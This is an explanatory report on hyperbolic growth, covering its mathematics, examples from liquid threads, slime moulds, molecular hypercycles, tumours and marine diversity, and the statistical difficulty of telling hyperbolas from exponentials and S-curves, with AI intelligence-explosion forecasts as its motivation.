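# Hyperbolic growth in nature, economies and technology, and what it can tell us about AI

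## What is hyperbolic growth?

Hyperbolic growth is growth in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, by a fixed factor, so that the fitted curve rises to infinity at a finite date. No real quantity is likely to get that far, so a hyperbolic pattern has to end somewhere. The main questions are how long such patterns have lasted, what ended them, and whether progress in artificial intelligence follows one now or could later. AI forecasters ask because AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" for the case in which this speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Efficiency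 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets the threshold at a feedback loop strong enough to accelerate progress even with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. The usual economic models of such a loop reduce to one short equation, whose solution is a hyperbola for some values of its exponent.

### The growth equation

Write A for the size of whatever is growing: people, dollars of output, the speed of a chip. The equation is

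dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the amount A gains per unit of time. On the right, k is a positive constant that sets the pace, and r, the feedback exponent, determines how strongly A's current size affects its growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) notes that economists typically choose this form because varying r alone produces several very different kinds of growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r-1). The kinds of growth differ in how this rate changes as A increases.

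If r is below 1, the rate falls. With r = 0, A gains the same amount every year and grows in a straight line, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With r = 1/2, A eventually grows as the square of time, and each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long.

If r equals 1, the rate stays at k whatever the size of A. This is exponential growth, and every doubling takes the same time. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of a bank account that pays 1% a year. Exponential growth doesn't require the things that grow to interact. If two separate populations each grow at 2% a year, so does their sum. David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) traces this point to a 1960 paper by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. The growth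 rate depends on a population's size only if its members affect one another, for example by competing for a limited resource, which slows growth as numbers rise, or by copying one another's inventions, which speeds it up.

If r is above 1, the percentage rate itself rises as A rises. To find how much time is left, add up the time that each small gain takes on the way from the present size to infinity. For r above 1 the total is finite:

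t* - t = 1 / ((r - 1) × g)

Here g is the percentage growth rate at time t, written as a decimal, and t* is the critical time, the date at which the curve becomes infinite. Put kA^(r-1) in place of g, solve for A, and the result is

A = C / (t* - t)^(1/(r - 1))

where C is a constant that depends on k and r. Mathematicians say that such a curve has a finite-time singularity.

Each time A doubles, g goes up by a factor of 2^(r-1), so the time left and the length of the next doubling both shrink by that factor. With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last; with r = 1.5, 71% as long; and with r = 1.1, 93% as long. Times that shrink by a fixed factor always add up to a finite total, however mild the shrinking. The total is twice the length of the first doubling for r = 2, 3.4 times for r = 1.5, and about 15 times for r = 1.1. As Johansen and Sornette (2001) observe in *Finite-time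 singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, a growth rate that rises with any positive power of size, no matter how small, is therefore enough to produce a singularity.

Ord retells a toy model by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, that makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose that AI systems supply all the labour needed to keep chip speeds doubling, and that the systems run on those same chips. Each doubling of speed then makes the researchers twice as fast and halves the wait for the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third half a year, and the whole infinite series is over in four. That is r = 2, the simple hyperbola. (Real chips have needed ever more labour and money per doubling, as Ord points out, so the model only illustrates the mechanism.)

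The fitted exponent r varies. The best-known hyperbola, which von Foerster's group fitted to world population, has r almost exactly 2 and a critical time in November 2026, according to the constants in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025). For world economic output between the years 1 and 1973, *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) favours a "quadratic" hyperbola, in which output is inversely proportional to the square of the time left before the critical time. This corresponds to r = 1.5.

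An exponent closer to 1 still leads to a singularity quickly if growth starts fast. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) work through an example with r = 1.39 and an initial growth rate that would double the quantity every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. Under hyperbolic growth, the first doubling takes 3.94 months and the singularity arrives after 16.65 months. They offer these numbers as an illustration, and the exponent comes from rough estimates about AI research.

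The sources use different notation. Roodman's B and Li and colleagues' ε both equal r - 1. Chan and colleagues use r for a different quantity, "returns to research effort".

### A worked example

For example, with r = 2, k = 0.01 and a starting value of 1, the solution is A = 100/(100 - t), with t in years. Its growth rate starts at 1% a year, and its critical time is year 100. For comparison, an exponential that also starts at 1 keeps growing at 1% a year.

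| Year | Hyperbola | Its growth rate per year | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 1.65 |
| 75 | 4 | 4% | 2.12 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 8% | 2.40 |
| 93.75 | 16 | 16% | 2.55 |
| 99 | 100 | 100% | 2.69 |

The two curves stay close for a long time. In year 20 the hyperbola is at 1.25 and the exponential at 1.22, a gap that rough data could easily hide. The hyperbola's first doubling takes half of the time to the singularity, but its tenth takes about five weeks. By then it has grown to roughly a thousand times its starting size. The exponential, which takes 69 years for each doubling, would reach that size around year 693.

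Exponential growth also exceeds every limit eventually, and economists are comfortable with that. Roodman (2020) reports in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the growth theorist Robert Solow thought it quite another matter to claim that a quantity would exceed any stated bound "before Christmas".

### Growth with a ceiling

Most things that start out growing exponentially run into a limit: food, space, customers. The standard equation for this adds a braking term:

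dA/dt = kA(1 - A/K)

K is the ceiling, which ecologists call the carrying capacity. While A is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket and the growth both approach zero. The result is the logistic curve, or S-curve. It is steepest at half the ceiling, but its percentage growth rate falls from the start, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Doubling from one-sixteenth of the ceiling to one-eighth takes 10% longer than it would under pure exponential growth, doubling again to one-quarter takes 22% longer, and doubling from there to half takes 58% longer. The next doubling would end at the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches.

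Johansen and Sornette show how the logistic equation can produce accelerating growth instead of levelling off. In their version, the percentage growth rate of a population is proportional to the gap between the population and its carrying capacity. Tools, farming, fertiliser and vaccines all raise the carrying capacity, and a bigger population produces more of them. If the capacity rises faster than in proportion to the population, the gap widens as the population grows, and the equation reduces to the growth equation with r above 1. Growth is therefore guaranteed to level off only if the carrying capacity stays fixed or rises too slowly to stay ahead of the population.

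Hyperbolic growth can also reach a limit. Ord expects a hyperbolic model to stop fitting at an earlier date than an exponential one would, but not necessarily at a lower level, because a hyperbola rises so steeply near the end.

### Faster than exponential, with no final date

Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising. Within the equation dA/dt = kA^r, super-exponential and hyperbolic growth are the same thing, because every r above 1 leads to a singularity. That is a peculiarity of this equation. Ord's counterexample is

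dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate is now log A (the natural logarithm), which rises slowly but without limit. The percentage growth rate of A is also the speed at which log A rises, so log A grows in proportion to itself. That makes log A an ordinary exponential and A an exponential of an exponential, which is called double exponential growth.

Start it at A = 2. After one unit of time A is 6.6, after two it is 168, after three 1.1 million, and after ten it is a number with 6,631 digits. It is still finite, and it stays finite at every later date. The lengths of the doublings explain why. They run 0.69, 0.41, 0.29, 0.22 and so on, always shorter, but the shrinking itself gets weaker. The nth doubling takes roughly 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without end. There is never a date by which infinitely many doublings have fitted in. (In general, a curve has a singularity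 only if its whole climb to infinity takes a finite total time.)

It is fair to question how seriously to take this in-between kind of growth, since a small change to the equation produces a different kind. Ord thinks it is plausible when the A and the log A have separate causes. For example, A might be the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution might rise with the logarithm of that number because colleagues help each other a little. The demographer Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology has double exponential solutions, according to Roodman. Ray Kurzweil, the person most associated with the term "technological singularity", preferred A log A because it avoids a mathematical singularity.

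A rising growth rate alone does not make growth hyperbolic. If a measure grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the rate kept climbing by ten points a month, the curve would never reach a singularity, so it would not be hyperbolic.

### What the infinity means

Almost nobody who fits these curves believes the quantity will actually become infinite. The working interpretation is Johansen and Sornette's, which Roodman quotes with approval, that singularities "are always mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena" and mark a transition to some new regime. When an equation gives an infinite answer, physicists conclude that it leaves out something that used to be negligible but no longer is. According to Li and colleagues, Chan and colleagues likewise interpret "infinite progress in finite time" in their own model as the point where the model breaks down.

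Roodman suggests that the factor missing from economic models is delay. Calculus treats innovation as infinitely many tiny steps that spread around the world at once, but real inventions take time to adopt. In his toy economy, which advances one generation at a time, output goes from 1 to 4 to 36. Growth keeps accelerating, but each generation adds only a finite amount, so output becomes enormous but never infinite.

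A limit on the speed of growth turns hyperbolic growth into exponential growth. Suppose the hyperbola in the worked example cannot grow faster than 10% a year. It reaches that limit in year 90, at A = 10, and continues as an ordinary exponential. In year 100, when A would otherwise have become infinite, it is about 27. The critical time t* is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how long the hyperbolic pattern can last, and the pattern may fail long before then.

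Johansen and Sornette go further and expect the change of regime to be fundamental and abrupt, like a phase transition. The equation alone does not support that, because what happens after growth stops following the hyperbola depends on factors the equation leaves out. In the example just given, what follows is undramatic.

### Measuring how long a pattern lasted

This report measures how long hyperbolic growth was sustained by the number of doublings over which the pattern held, rather than by years. The same measure can be used for a crack in a rock and for the world economy. Equal spans of time can contain very different amounts of growth. In the worked example, the first ten years contain about a seventh of a doubling, while the ten years from 87.5 to 97.5 contain 2.3. A fit across a few months may cover a thousandfold increase, far more growth than some fits across a century. The example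 with the speed limit sustained hyperbolic growth for 3.3 doublings, which took 90 years.

A fit to a single doubling can't show whether growth is accelerating. Two doublings give one ratio between successive doubling times, and a third is needed to check whether that ratio stays fixed, as it must on a hyperbola, or drifts towards 1, as it does under A log A. If the data are noisy, the check needs more than three doublings.

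The number of doublings depends on the scale. Ord's example is chess, where programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale. Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Those odds double with about every 120 Elo points, so a climb from 1,200 to 2,400 doubles the rating once and the odds about ten times.

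## Where does growth towards a finite time occur in nature, and what stops it?

Growth towards a finite time takes two forms in nature. In the first, a fixed amount of material concentrates, as when a liquid thread narrows until it snaps or scattered cells crowd into one spot. The curvature of the thread or the density of the cells increases towards infinity, but the volume of liquid and the number of cells stay the same. Slopes and volcanoes whose movements speed up before they fail are closer to this kind. In the second, the total itself grows, as the mass of a tumour does. Only this second kind resembles an economy or a technology. To double, a growing total has to add as much as it has accumulated in its whole history. Concentration needs no new material, so curvature or density can double more times before something stops it.

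### Liquid threads

A drop about to fall from a tap hangs by a neck of water that thins and then breaks. Eggers, in *Singularities in droplet pinching with vanishing viscosity*, attributes the break to surface tension, which reduces the liquid's surface area by contracting the neck until its radius reaches zero at a point. Surface tension squeezes the neck harder as it thins.

In a viscous liquid, surface tension γ does the squeezing and viscosity μ resists. Dividing γ by μ gives a speed, and no other combination of the two does. If nothing else matters, the radius h of the neck has to shrink at a constant speed:

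h = c(γ/μ)(t* - t)

Here c is a pure number, which *The role of self-similarity in singularities of PDE's* (2008) gives as 0.0335 for a thread inside another liquid. Because the neck narrows at constant speed, its curvature, 1/h, follows a simple hyperbola with r = 2, and each halving of the neck takes half as long as the last. In a runny liquid such as water, inertia rather than viscosity holds back the squeezing at first. The same argument from units then makes the radius proportional to (t* - t)^(2/3), so r = 2.5 for the curvature.

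The final stage hardly depends on how the thread started. In *Self-similar breakup of a viscous liquid filament with a solid particle* (2026), the minimum radii of simulated filaments containing particles of different sizes all ended up on the same curve when plotted against the time left. Mathematically, a thread can keep its shape in many ways while it shrinks, but only one normally appears. *Stability of similarity solutions of viscous thread pinch-off* (2021) helps explain why by showing that the basic solution, unlike the next one, recovers from small disturbances.

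In theory, the law can hold while a neck thins from a millimetre to a nanometre, the width of a few molecules, which doubles its curvature 20 times. A camera that resolves a micrometre can follow at most ten of those doublings. The first few may not follow the law, since in the low-viscosity simulations that Eggers discusses, the thread began to show its universal shape only after the neck had shrunk to about a twentieth of its initial radius, a little over four halvings. The pattern ends because the equations describe a continuous liquid, and a neck a few molecules wide no longer behaves like one. The thread then breaks, and surface tension pulls the loose ends back into round drops.

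An equation can also reach a singularity before the event it is meant to describe. When Eggers left viscosity out of a simplified model of a slender liquid thread, the slope of the thread's surface became infinite before the neck had narrowed to zero width, so the model fails before the thread breaks.

### Cells that gather in one place

Starving amoebae of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* release a chemical and move towards higher concentrations of it. A crowd releases more of the chemical and so attracts more cells. *Existence of finite time blow-up in Keller-Segel system* (2023) traces the standard model of this process to Evelyn Keller and Lee Segel. In a simple version, for cells on a flat surface, it reads

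∂u/∂t = Δu - ∇·(u∇v), with -Δv = u

where u is the density of cells and v the concentration of the chemical. The term Δu spreads the cells out through random movement, and the term after it moves them towards more of the chemical. At the densest point, random movement can only thin the crowd, while the attraction term works out at u². The peak density A therefore satisfies

dA/dt ≤ A²

Attraction alone would produce the simple hyperbola, with r = 2, and random movement works against it.

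Whether the cells spread out or collapse depends on their total mass, M. In the model's units, random movement raises the cells' mean squared distance from their centre by 4 per unit of time, and attraction lowers it by M/2π. The two effects balance at M = 8π, about 25. Above that threshold, the mean squared distance falls at a constant rate and would reach zero in a finite time, so the density must become infinite by then. With M = 16π, for example, it falls by 4 per unit of time, so a cloud with an initial mean squared distance of 1 collapses within a quarter of a unit. Exactly at the threshold, according to *Existence and stability of infinite time blow-up in the Keller-Segel system* (2019), the collapse takes infinitely long, at least if the mean squared distance is finite. Mao, Liu and Li (2025), in *Critical mass for finite-time chemotactic collapse in the critical dimension via comparison*,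 prove that a four-dimensional variant also has a threshold, at 64π².

No new cells form during any of this, because the equations conserve total mass, as noted in *Refined description and stability for singular solutions of the 2D Keller-Segel system* (2019). These theorems treat cells as taking up no room, whereas real amoebae stop packing closer once they touch. If they start out spread over a surface and cover 1% of it, their density can double at most 6.6 times before a single layer completely covers the area where they gather.

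### Molecules that help each other copy

The total does grow in a hypercycle, a loop of self-replicating molecules in which each helps the next to copy itself. In *Hypercycle*, Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz (2016) credit the idea to Manfred Eigen, who introduced it in 1971 and later developed it with Peter Schuster. Eigen and Schuster wanted to explain how early life could have kept its genetic information. Copying errors limit how long a primitive molecule can be before its information degrades, but several short molecules that depend on one another can preserve more than any of them could alone.

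A molecule in the loop multiplies in proportion to both its own numbers and those of its helper, because each copy serves as a template and the helper aids the copying. If all members are equally common, each follows dA/dt = kA², so r = 2.

This leads to what Szostak and colleagues call "once-for-ever" selection. Under exponential growth, a newcomer that multiplies faster eventually overtakes an established rival, however few copies it starts with. Under hyperbolic growth, a loop's percentage growth rate is k times its number of copies, so a large head start can outweigh a better design. If the established loop has 1,000 copies of each molecule and a newcomer has one copy of each but twice the k, the established loop grows at a rate of 1,000k and the newcomer at 2k, so the newcomer loses. To win, the newcomer would need a k more than 1,000 times as large.

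Raw material sets the limit. If the supply is enough for R molecules, a natural way to write this is

dA/dt = kA²(1 - A/R)

The percentage growth rate is then kA(1 - A/R), which rises until half the material is used up and falls after that. If A starts at a thousandth of R, its percentage growth rate rises for about nine doublings, after which there is only enough material left for one more.

The figure of nine doublings is illustrative rather than measured. Szostak and colleagues describe the hypercycle as an abstract model of molecules that hypothetically existed on the early Earth. Such loops also might not have lasted. *Law of Mass Action Type Chemical Mechanisms for Modeling Autocatalysis and Hypercycles* recounts the biologist John Maynard Smith's objection that they are unstable, and adds that they would need some form of compartment to work in reality.

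### Tumours

Researchers have measured the growing total in tumours. In *Universal scaling laws rule explosive growth in human cancers*, Pérez-García, Calvo and colleagues (2020) fitted the growth equation with tumour volume in place of A. Their exponent β is the feedback exponent r.

Most of their patients had a single PET scan at diagnosis, which shows how much of a radioactive sugar the tumour takes up. If total uptake scales as volume to a power greater than 1, larger tumours take up more sugar per cubic centimetre, presumably because their cells divide faster. The exponent was 1.18 for 76 head and neck cancers, 1.25 for 175 lung cancers, 1.31 for 54 breast cancers and 1.39 for 23 rectal cancers. These values cluster around 5/4. If growth scaled with volume in the same way, each doubling would take 84% as long as the last.

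*Cancer as a Model System for Testing Metabolic Scaling Theory* challenges this method. Total uptake is volume multiplied by average uptake, so volume appears on both sides of the comparison, which could spuriously push the exponent above 1. Using data from 535 lung cancer patients, the paper finds exponents of 0.64 and 0.70. The 0.64 is weak evidence against acceleration because it relates volume to the highest uptake anywhere in the tumour. That uptake is a concentration, and if concentration rises with volume, total uptake rises faster than volume. The 0.70 is a bigger problem because it describes how the sugar-consuming part of a tumour grows with the whole, and Pérez-García and colleagues measured uptake against the sugar-consuming part only. Against the whole tumour, their exponent would fall from 5/4 to roughly 0.88, although the uncertainty in the 0.70 is large enough that it could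 still be above 1.

In any case, one scan each from many patients can't show a tumour speeding up. That takes repeated scans of untreated tumours, which are rare because doctors usually treat a cancer once they find it. Pérez-García and colleagues found a few such patients, along with some who had benign lung tumours called hamartomas:

| Tumour | Patients | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Brain metastases | 5 | 1.49 |
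| Lung cancers | 5 | 1.36 ± 0.29 |
| Low-grade gliomas | 6 | 1.47 ± 0.27 |
| Atypical meningiomas | 6 | 1.69 ± 0.45 |
| Lung hamartomas (benign) | 6 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

Only the malignant tumours accelerated. A follow-up by members of the same group, *Growth exponents reflect evolutionary processes and treatment response in brain metastases* (Ocaña-Tienda, Pérez-Beteta and colleagues, 2023), found a median exponent of 1.59 in ten untreated brain metastases and about 0.65 in 86 that were growing during or after treatment. The study included only tumours that had grown between every pair of scans. This doesn't seem to have favoured high exponents, since the treated tumours met the same condition and had a median well below 1.

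The individual exponents are much less certain than the contrast between the groups. Each metastasis had three scans, and the equation has three unknowns, so it fits any three such points exactly and the fit can't show whether the equation is right. Ocaña-Tienda and colleagues checked how much the exponents changed when they added random errors of up to 5% to the volumes. They counted an exponent as stable if it shifted by less than 0.5 on average, but a shift of 0.5 is nearly enough to bring 1.59 down to 1, which is exponential growth. They also note that radiation necrosis, tissue damage that can look like a returning tumour, has even higher exponents than untreated metastases, so a high exponent doesn't prove the mechanism they propose.

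That mechanism is evolution within the tumour. As a tumour grows, mutations produce cells that divide faster, and these gradually replace the others. In a simulation by Ocaña-Tienda and colleagues, an aggressive cell type went from 10% of the tumour to 94% in eight months, and the fitted exponent was 1.53. Tumours with only one cell type had exponents below 0.7.

A single takeover by a faster-growing cell type can't sustain hyperbolic growth, though. If 90% of a tumour's cells multiply at 10% a month and the rest at 20%, the tumour's overall growth rate starts at 11% a month and climbs towards 20% without exceeding it. A short series of scans from the middle of that climb would look super-exponential. Ever faster cell types would have to keep emerging to sustain the pattern, and Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that growth could level off if none did. They also raise the possibility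 that very small tumours grow slowly at first for other reasons, which could look the same with only a few data points.

Other evidence favours slower growth. *The growth law of primary breast cancer* (1998) used screening data to infer a law in which small tumours have a larger share of growing cells than large ones. In *Universal principles of cell population growth follow from local contact inhibition*, Kimmel, Marzban and colleagues (2026) derive five classical tumour growth laws, none of them hyperbolic, from the way crowded cells stop dividing. But they compared their theory with cells in laboratory dishes, and Pérez-García and colleagues argue that such cultures lose the genetic variety that drives acceleration in patients.

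Tumours also have little room to keep accelerating. The metastases in the 2023 study had a median volume of about half a cubic centimetre at the first scan. A tumour that size reaches 100 cubic centimetres, which is very large for a brain tumour, in fewer than eight doublings. Lack of space and nutrients, treatment or the patient's death ends the acceleration long before the critical time. In the mouse experiments, the tumours had nearly filled the brain by day 25, and the researchers dropped the later measurements because they expected the lack of space to distort growth. The evidence supports acceleration in some untreated cancers over a short stretch, but it doesn't establish that the acceleration follows a hyperbola.

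### Marine biodiversity

The longest hyperbolic trend claimed in biology is the growth of marine diversity over more than 500 million years. Markov and Korotayev (2007) report in *Phanerozoic marine biodiversity follows a hyperbolic trend* that the diversity of marine life since the Cambrian fits a hyperbola much better than an exponential or a logistic curve. They borrowed the model from research on human population. In an exponential model, diversity grows because more ancestors have more descendants. Grinin, Markov and Korotayev propose in *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Evolutionary Macrotrends* an additional feedback loop in which more diversity makes ecological communities more complex, and more complex communities support more diversity.

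The comparison with other curves is less decisive than it sounds. A single logistic curve levels off only once, so it will fit poorly to a record that flattens and later rises again. A sum of several logistic curves, one for each major group of animals, can follow that pattern, and so can exponential growth interrupted by mass extinctions.

The larger doubt is about the data, because younger rocks are more plentiful and better preserved. Palaeontologists therefore find more of the species that lived recently, and a raw count can rise even if diversity doesn't. Alroy, Aberhan and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Phanerozoic trends in the global diversity of marine invertebrates*, using records of 3.5 million fossil specimens. With older counting methods, they reproduced the steep rise of the last 145 million years or so, where a hyperbola should be most visible. Once they corrected for uneven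 sampling, the rise was modest, with no clear trend after the middle of the Cretaceous, around 100 million years ago.

In the corrected record, diversity in the Neogene, which began 23 million years ago, was less than twice its level in the middle of the Palaeozoic, some 400 million years ago. That increase is too small to distinguish a hyperbola from any other rising curve.

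## How can a hyperbola be told from an exponential, an S-curve or a change of trend?

Even records that cover many more doublings than the marine diversity record can mislead, because several curves often fit noisy data about equally well. Plotting the data in three ways makes the curves easier to tell apart.

### Three diagnostic plots

The most familiar plot shows the logarithm of size against time. On this plot, exponential growth is a straight line and hyperbolic growth bends upwards, but so do other kinds of super-exponential growth.

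Plotting the reciprocal of size, 1/A, against time tests specifically for a simple hyperbola. In the worked example from the start, A = 100/(100 - t), the reciprocal is 1 - t/100, a straight line that reaches zero in year 100. *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (Nielsen, 2017) recommends this plot because no other kind of growth produces a straight line. That is true of exact curves, but a short stretch of any smooth curve looks nearly straight. The plot can also be confusing at first, because a slowdown in growth bends the line upwards.

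Plotting the logarithm of the growth rate against the logarithm of size gives a straight line for every r, because the growth rate is kA^(r-1). The line has slope r - 1, and you don't have to guess the critical time t* first to make the plot.

| Kind of growth | Log size against time | 1/A against time | Log growth rate against log size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | straight | falls ever more slowly, never reaches zero | flat |
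| Hyperbola, r = 2 | bends up | straight, reaches zero at t* | straight, slope 1 |
| Hyperbola, other r | bends up | curved, reaches zero at t* | straight, slope r - 1 |
| Double exponential (A log A) | bends up | curved, never reaches zero | rises, but flattens |
| Logistic | straight, then levels off | levels off at 1/K | flat, then falls |
| Exponential with one jump in its rate | two straight pieces | two curved pieces, never reaches zero | flat, with one step |

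The last plot is sensitive to measurement error because growth rates are calculated from differences between measurements. If something grows by 2% between two measurements that each have an error of about 5%, the error in the growth rate is around seven percentage points. *Mathematics of Predicting Growth* (Nielsen, 2015) suggests smoothing the data with a polynomial before calculating growth rates. This makes the trend clearer but also makes any sudden jump look gradual. Errors in size can tilt the line too, because size affects both axes. A measurement that is too high makes the growth after it look too low.

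### How many doublings it takes

Over the first doubling of the worked example, an exponential that starts at 0.97 and grows at 1.39% a year stays within 3% of the hyperbola. The gap widens quickly as the record gets longer, and it widens more slowly if r is closer to 1. This table gives the largest gap between a hyperbola and the exponential that fits it best:

| Doublings in the record | r = 1.25 | r = 2 |
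|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 12% |
| 3 | 7% | 29% |
| 4 | 13% | 55% |
| 5 | 20% | 92% |

Pérez-García and colleagues found an r of roughly 1.25 in scans of several cancers. Distinguishing that from exponential growth over three doublings would require measurements accurate to within a few per cent, or enough of them for the errors to average out.

Cell biologists have a similar problem telling linear growth from exponential growth. A bacterium roughly doubles in size before it divides, and over one doubling a straight line (r = 0) also stays within 3% of an exponential. *Distinguishing between linear and exponential cell growth during the division cycle* argues that studies of single cells can't statistically separate the two. *On distinguishability among cell-division models based on population and single-cell-level distributions* (2025) proposes new statistical tests but still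 calls the task challenging.

The critical time is even harder to estimate from a short record. Three curves stay within 3% of the worked example over its first doubling: a hyperbola with r = 3 that becomes infinite in year 67, one with r = 1.5 that becomes infinite in year 171, and the exponential, which has no critical time.

### Why early data don't fix the ceiling

A logistic curve raises the opposite problem, because growth that is about to level off can look as if it will continue indefinitely. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and its growth rate is 1% × (1 - A/100) a year, where A is its current size, so it can never exceed 100. While it grows from 1 to 10, which is 3.3 doublings, the best-fitting exponential stays within about 1.3% of it. If the minus sign is changed to a plus, the growth rate becomes a constant plus a part that rises with size, a form that Nielsen (2015) analyses.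 The quantity also stays within 1.3% of an exponential as it grows from 1 to 10, which takes about 222 years, but it becomes infinite in year 462. A record that looks exponential could therefore come from growth that will level off, growth that would become infinite in a finite time, or growth that will do neither.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why S-curves are so hard to forecast. Early data reveal much about the initial growth rate but very little about the later slowdown. In the logistic equation, growth slows slightly from the start, so perfect early measurements would reveal the ceiling, but real processes may not slow that early. In one of the paper's examples, growth is exactly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, so even an infinite number of perfect measurements below that point would leave the ceiling unknown.

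Noise makes it even harder to estimate the ceiling at which an S-curve levels off. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) estimated a logistic ceiling without data from the late stage of growth and found an extremely wide range of plausible values. Temporarily changing the ceiling during an experiment might help to measure it, but *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) finds that this helps less early on, when the ceiling has little effect on growth.

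Estimates of an S-curve's ceiling become useful once the data cover about half of the curve. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, a study by Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis, fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. If the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling was below 20%, with 90% confidence. This assumes that the growth is logistic. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) adds that fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis tried to correct for this when he forecast the number of American Nobel laureates, but the forecast was 18% too low ten years later.

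Sandberg and colleagues describe a related bias, in which the fitted curve starts to slow down near the date of the fit, whatever that date is. A July 2020 paper forecast a total of 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but the count was at least ten times as high by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of official forecasts that growth in solar power was about to level off, which were repeatedly wrong.

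Even a visible slowdown doesn't guarantee a peak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, when lockdown was already slowing their growth. The model matched the past well but gave only a 26% chance that the measures in force would bring cases to a peak; otherwise, growth would continue exponentially at a lower rate. Cases did peak around 18 April, after Spain had tightened the lockdown. Fitting the model to error-free artificial data still left a wide range of possible futures.

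The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls from the start, so a sustained rise in that rate rules out a single logistic curve. There may still be a ceiling, because the rate can rise at first and then fall as material runs short, as in the hypercycle.

### Fits that look better than they are

Many studies plot the logarithm of size against the logarithm of the time left, t* - t. On this plot, every hyperbola is a straight line. But t* is unknown, so analysts usually choose the value that makes the line straightest, and this choice can make exponential growth look hyperbolic. For example, if a quantity grows at 1% a year for 208 years, doubling three times, and the analyst puts t* 180 years after the last data point, a hyperbola with r = 1.37 stays within about 10% of the data.

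The logarithmic time axis also gives a lot of space to the last few observations. With t* = 100, the nine years from 90 to 99 take up as much of the axis as the first 90 years. If t* is close to the end of the record, one or two late points can largely determine the slope.

Transforming the data changes how much each error counts. Suppose every measurement in the worked example has a 5% error. On a plot of 1/A, this moves a point at A = 1 by 0.05 but a point at A = 16 by only 0.003. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the data and the curve, then gives the early error 256 times as much weight as the late one, whereas without the transformation the late error gets 256 times as much. On a logarithmic scale both count equally, which is appropriate if the errors are similar in percentage terms. Nielsen (2017) acknowledges that reciprocals magnify discrepancies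 at small sizes, so a poor fit at the start of such a plot may not matter much.

Compilers of historical series often fill the gaps between real estimates. If a compiler assumes constant growth between an estimate for 1500 and one for 1600, the series will contain a century of perfect exponential growth, whatever happened in those years. The extra values also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If ten real estimates favour one curve over another by 3 to 1, someone who turns them into 100 values and treats these as independent will get odds of about 59,000 to 1.

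If interpolated values are unavoidable, checks on them should leave out whole stretches of data at a time, because anyone can reconstruct a single missing value from its neighbours. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this in its tests of AI progress, leaving out a continuous tenth of its daily series at a time.

### How averaging can hide the growth law

A common way to deal with noisy data is to sort them into bins and plot each bin's average. Kar, Tiruvadi-Krishnan and colleagues found in *Distinguishing different modes of growth using single-cell data* (2021) that binning can make exponential growth look non-exponential, and that a closely related plot makes linear growth look exponential.

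Researchers measured how *E. coli* bacteria grow between birth and division. If a cell grows exponentially, the logarithm of the ratio of its length at division to its length at birth equals its growth rate multiplied by the time between the two. A standard test plots this logarithm against that time multiplied by the average growth rate of all the cells. Exponential growth should give a line with a slope of 1. For 816 cells, the slope was 0.3 and the binned averages flattened out at long times, which looked like good evidence against exponential growth.

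The researchers then simulated 2,500 cells that all grew exponentially, and the same kind of pattern appeared. The cells grew at different rates, and those that took longest to divide were mostly slow growers, which lowered the averages in the bins for long times. Swapping the axes brought the slope back to 1. But the swapped plot gave a slope of 1.04 for simulated cells that grew linearly, so it couldn't distinguish linear from exponential growth either.

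Plotting each cell's growth rate against its age worked better. In simulations, the line was flat for exponential growth, fell for linear growth and rose for super-exponential growth. A plot of growth speed against size was less reliable because, under one model of cell division, it made exponentially growing cells appear to speed up when they were large. The third diagnostic plot for hyperbolas also relates growth to size, so averages taken over many cells, firms or countries could produce the same false acceleration.

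Kar and colleagues used the age plot and found that real *E. coli* lengthened faster than exponentially late in the cell cycle, but a single doubling is too little growth to establish a hyperbola.

### A single break

A one-off change of trend can also look like steady acceleration. Suppose something grows at 1% a year for 50 years and at 3% a year for the next 50. The best-fitting single exponential differs from this path by up to 28%, while a hyperbola with r of about 1.7 and a critical time near year 126 stays within about 11%. Anyone who compares only those two curves will choose the hyperbola and predict a singularity about 26 years after the end of the record.

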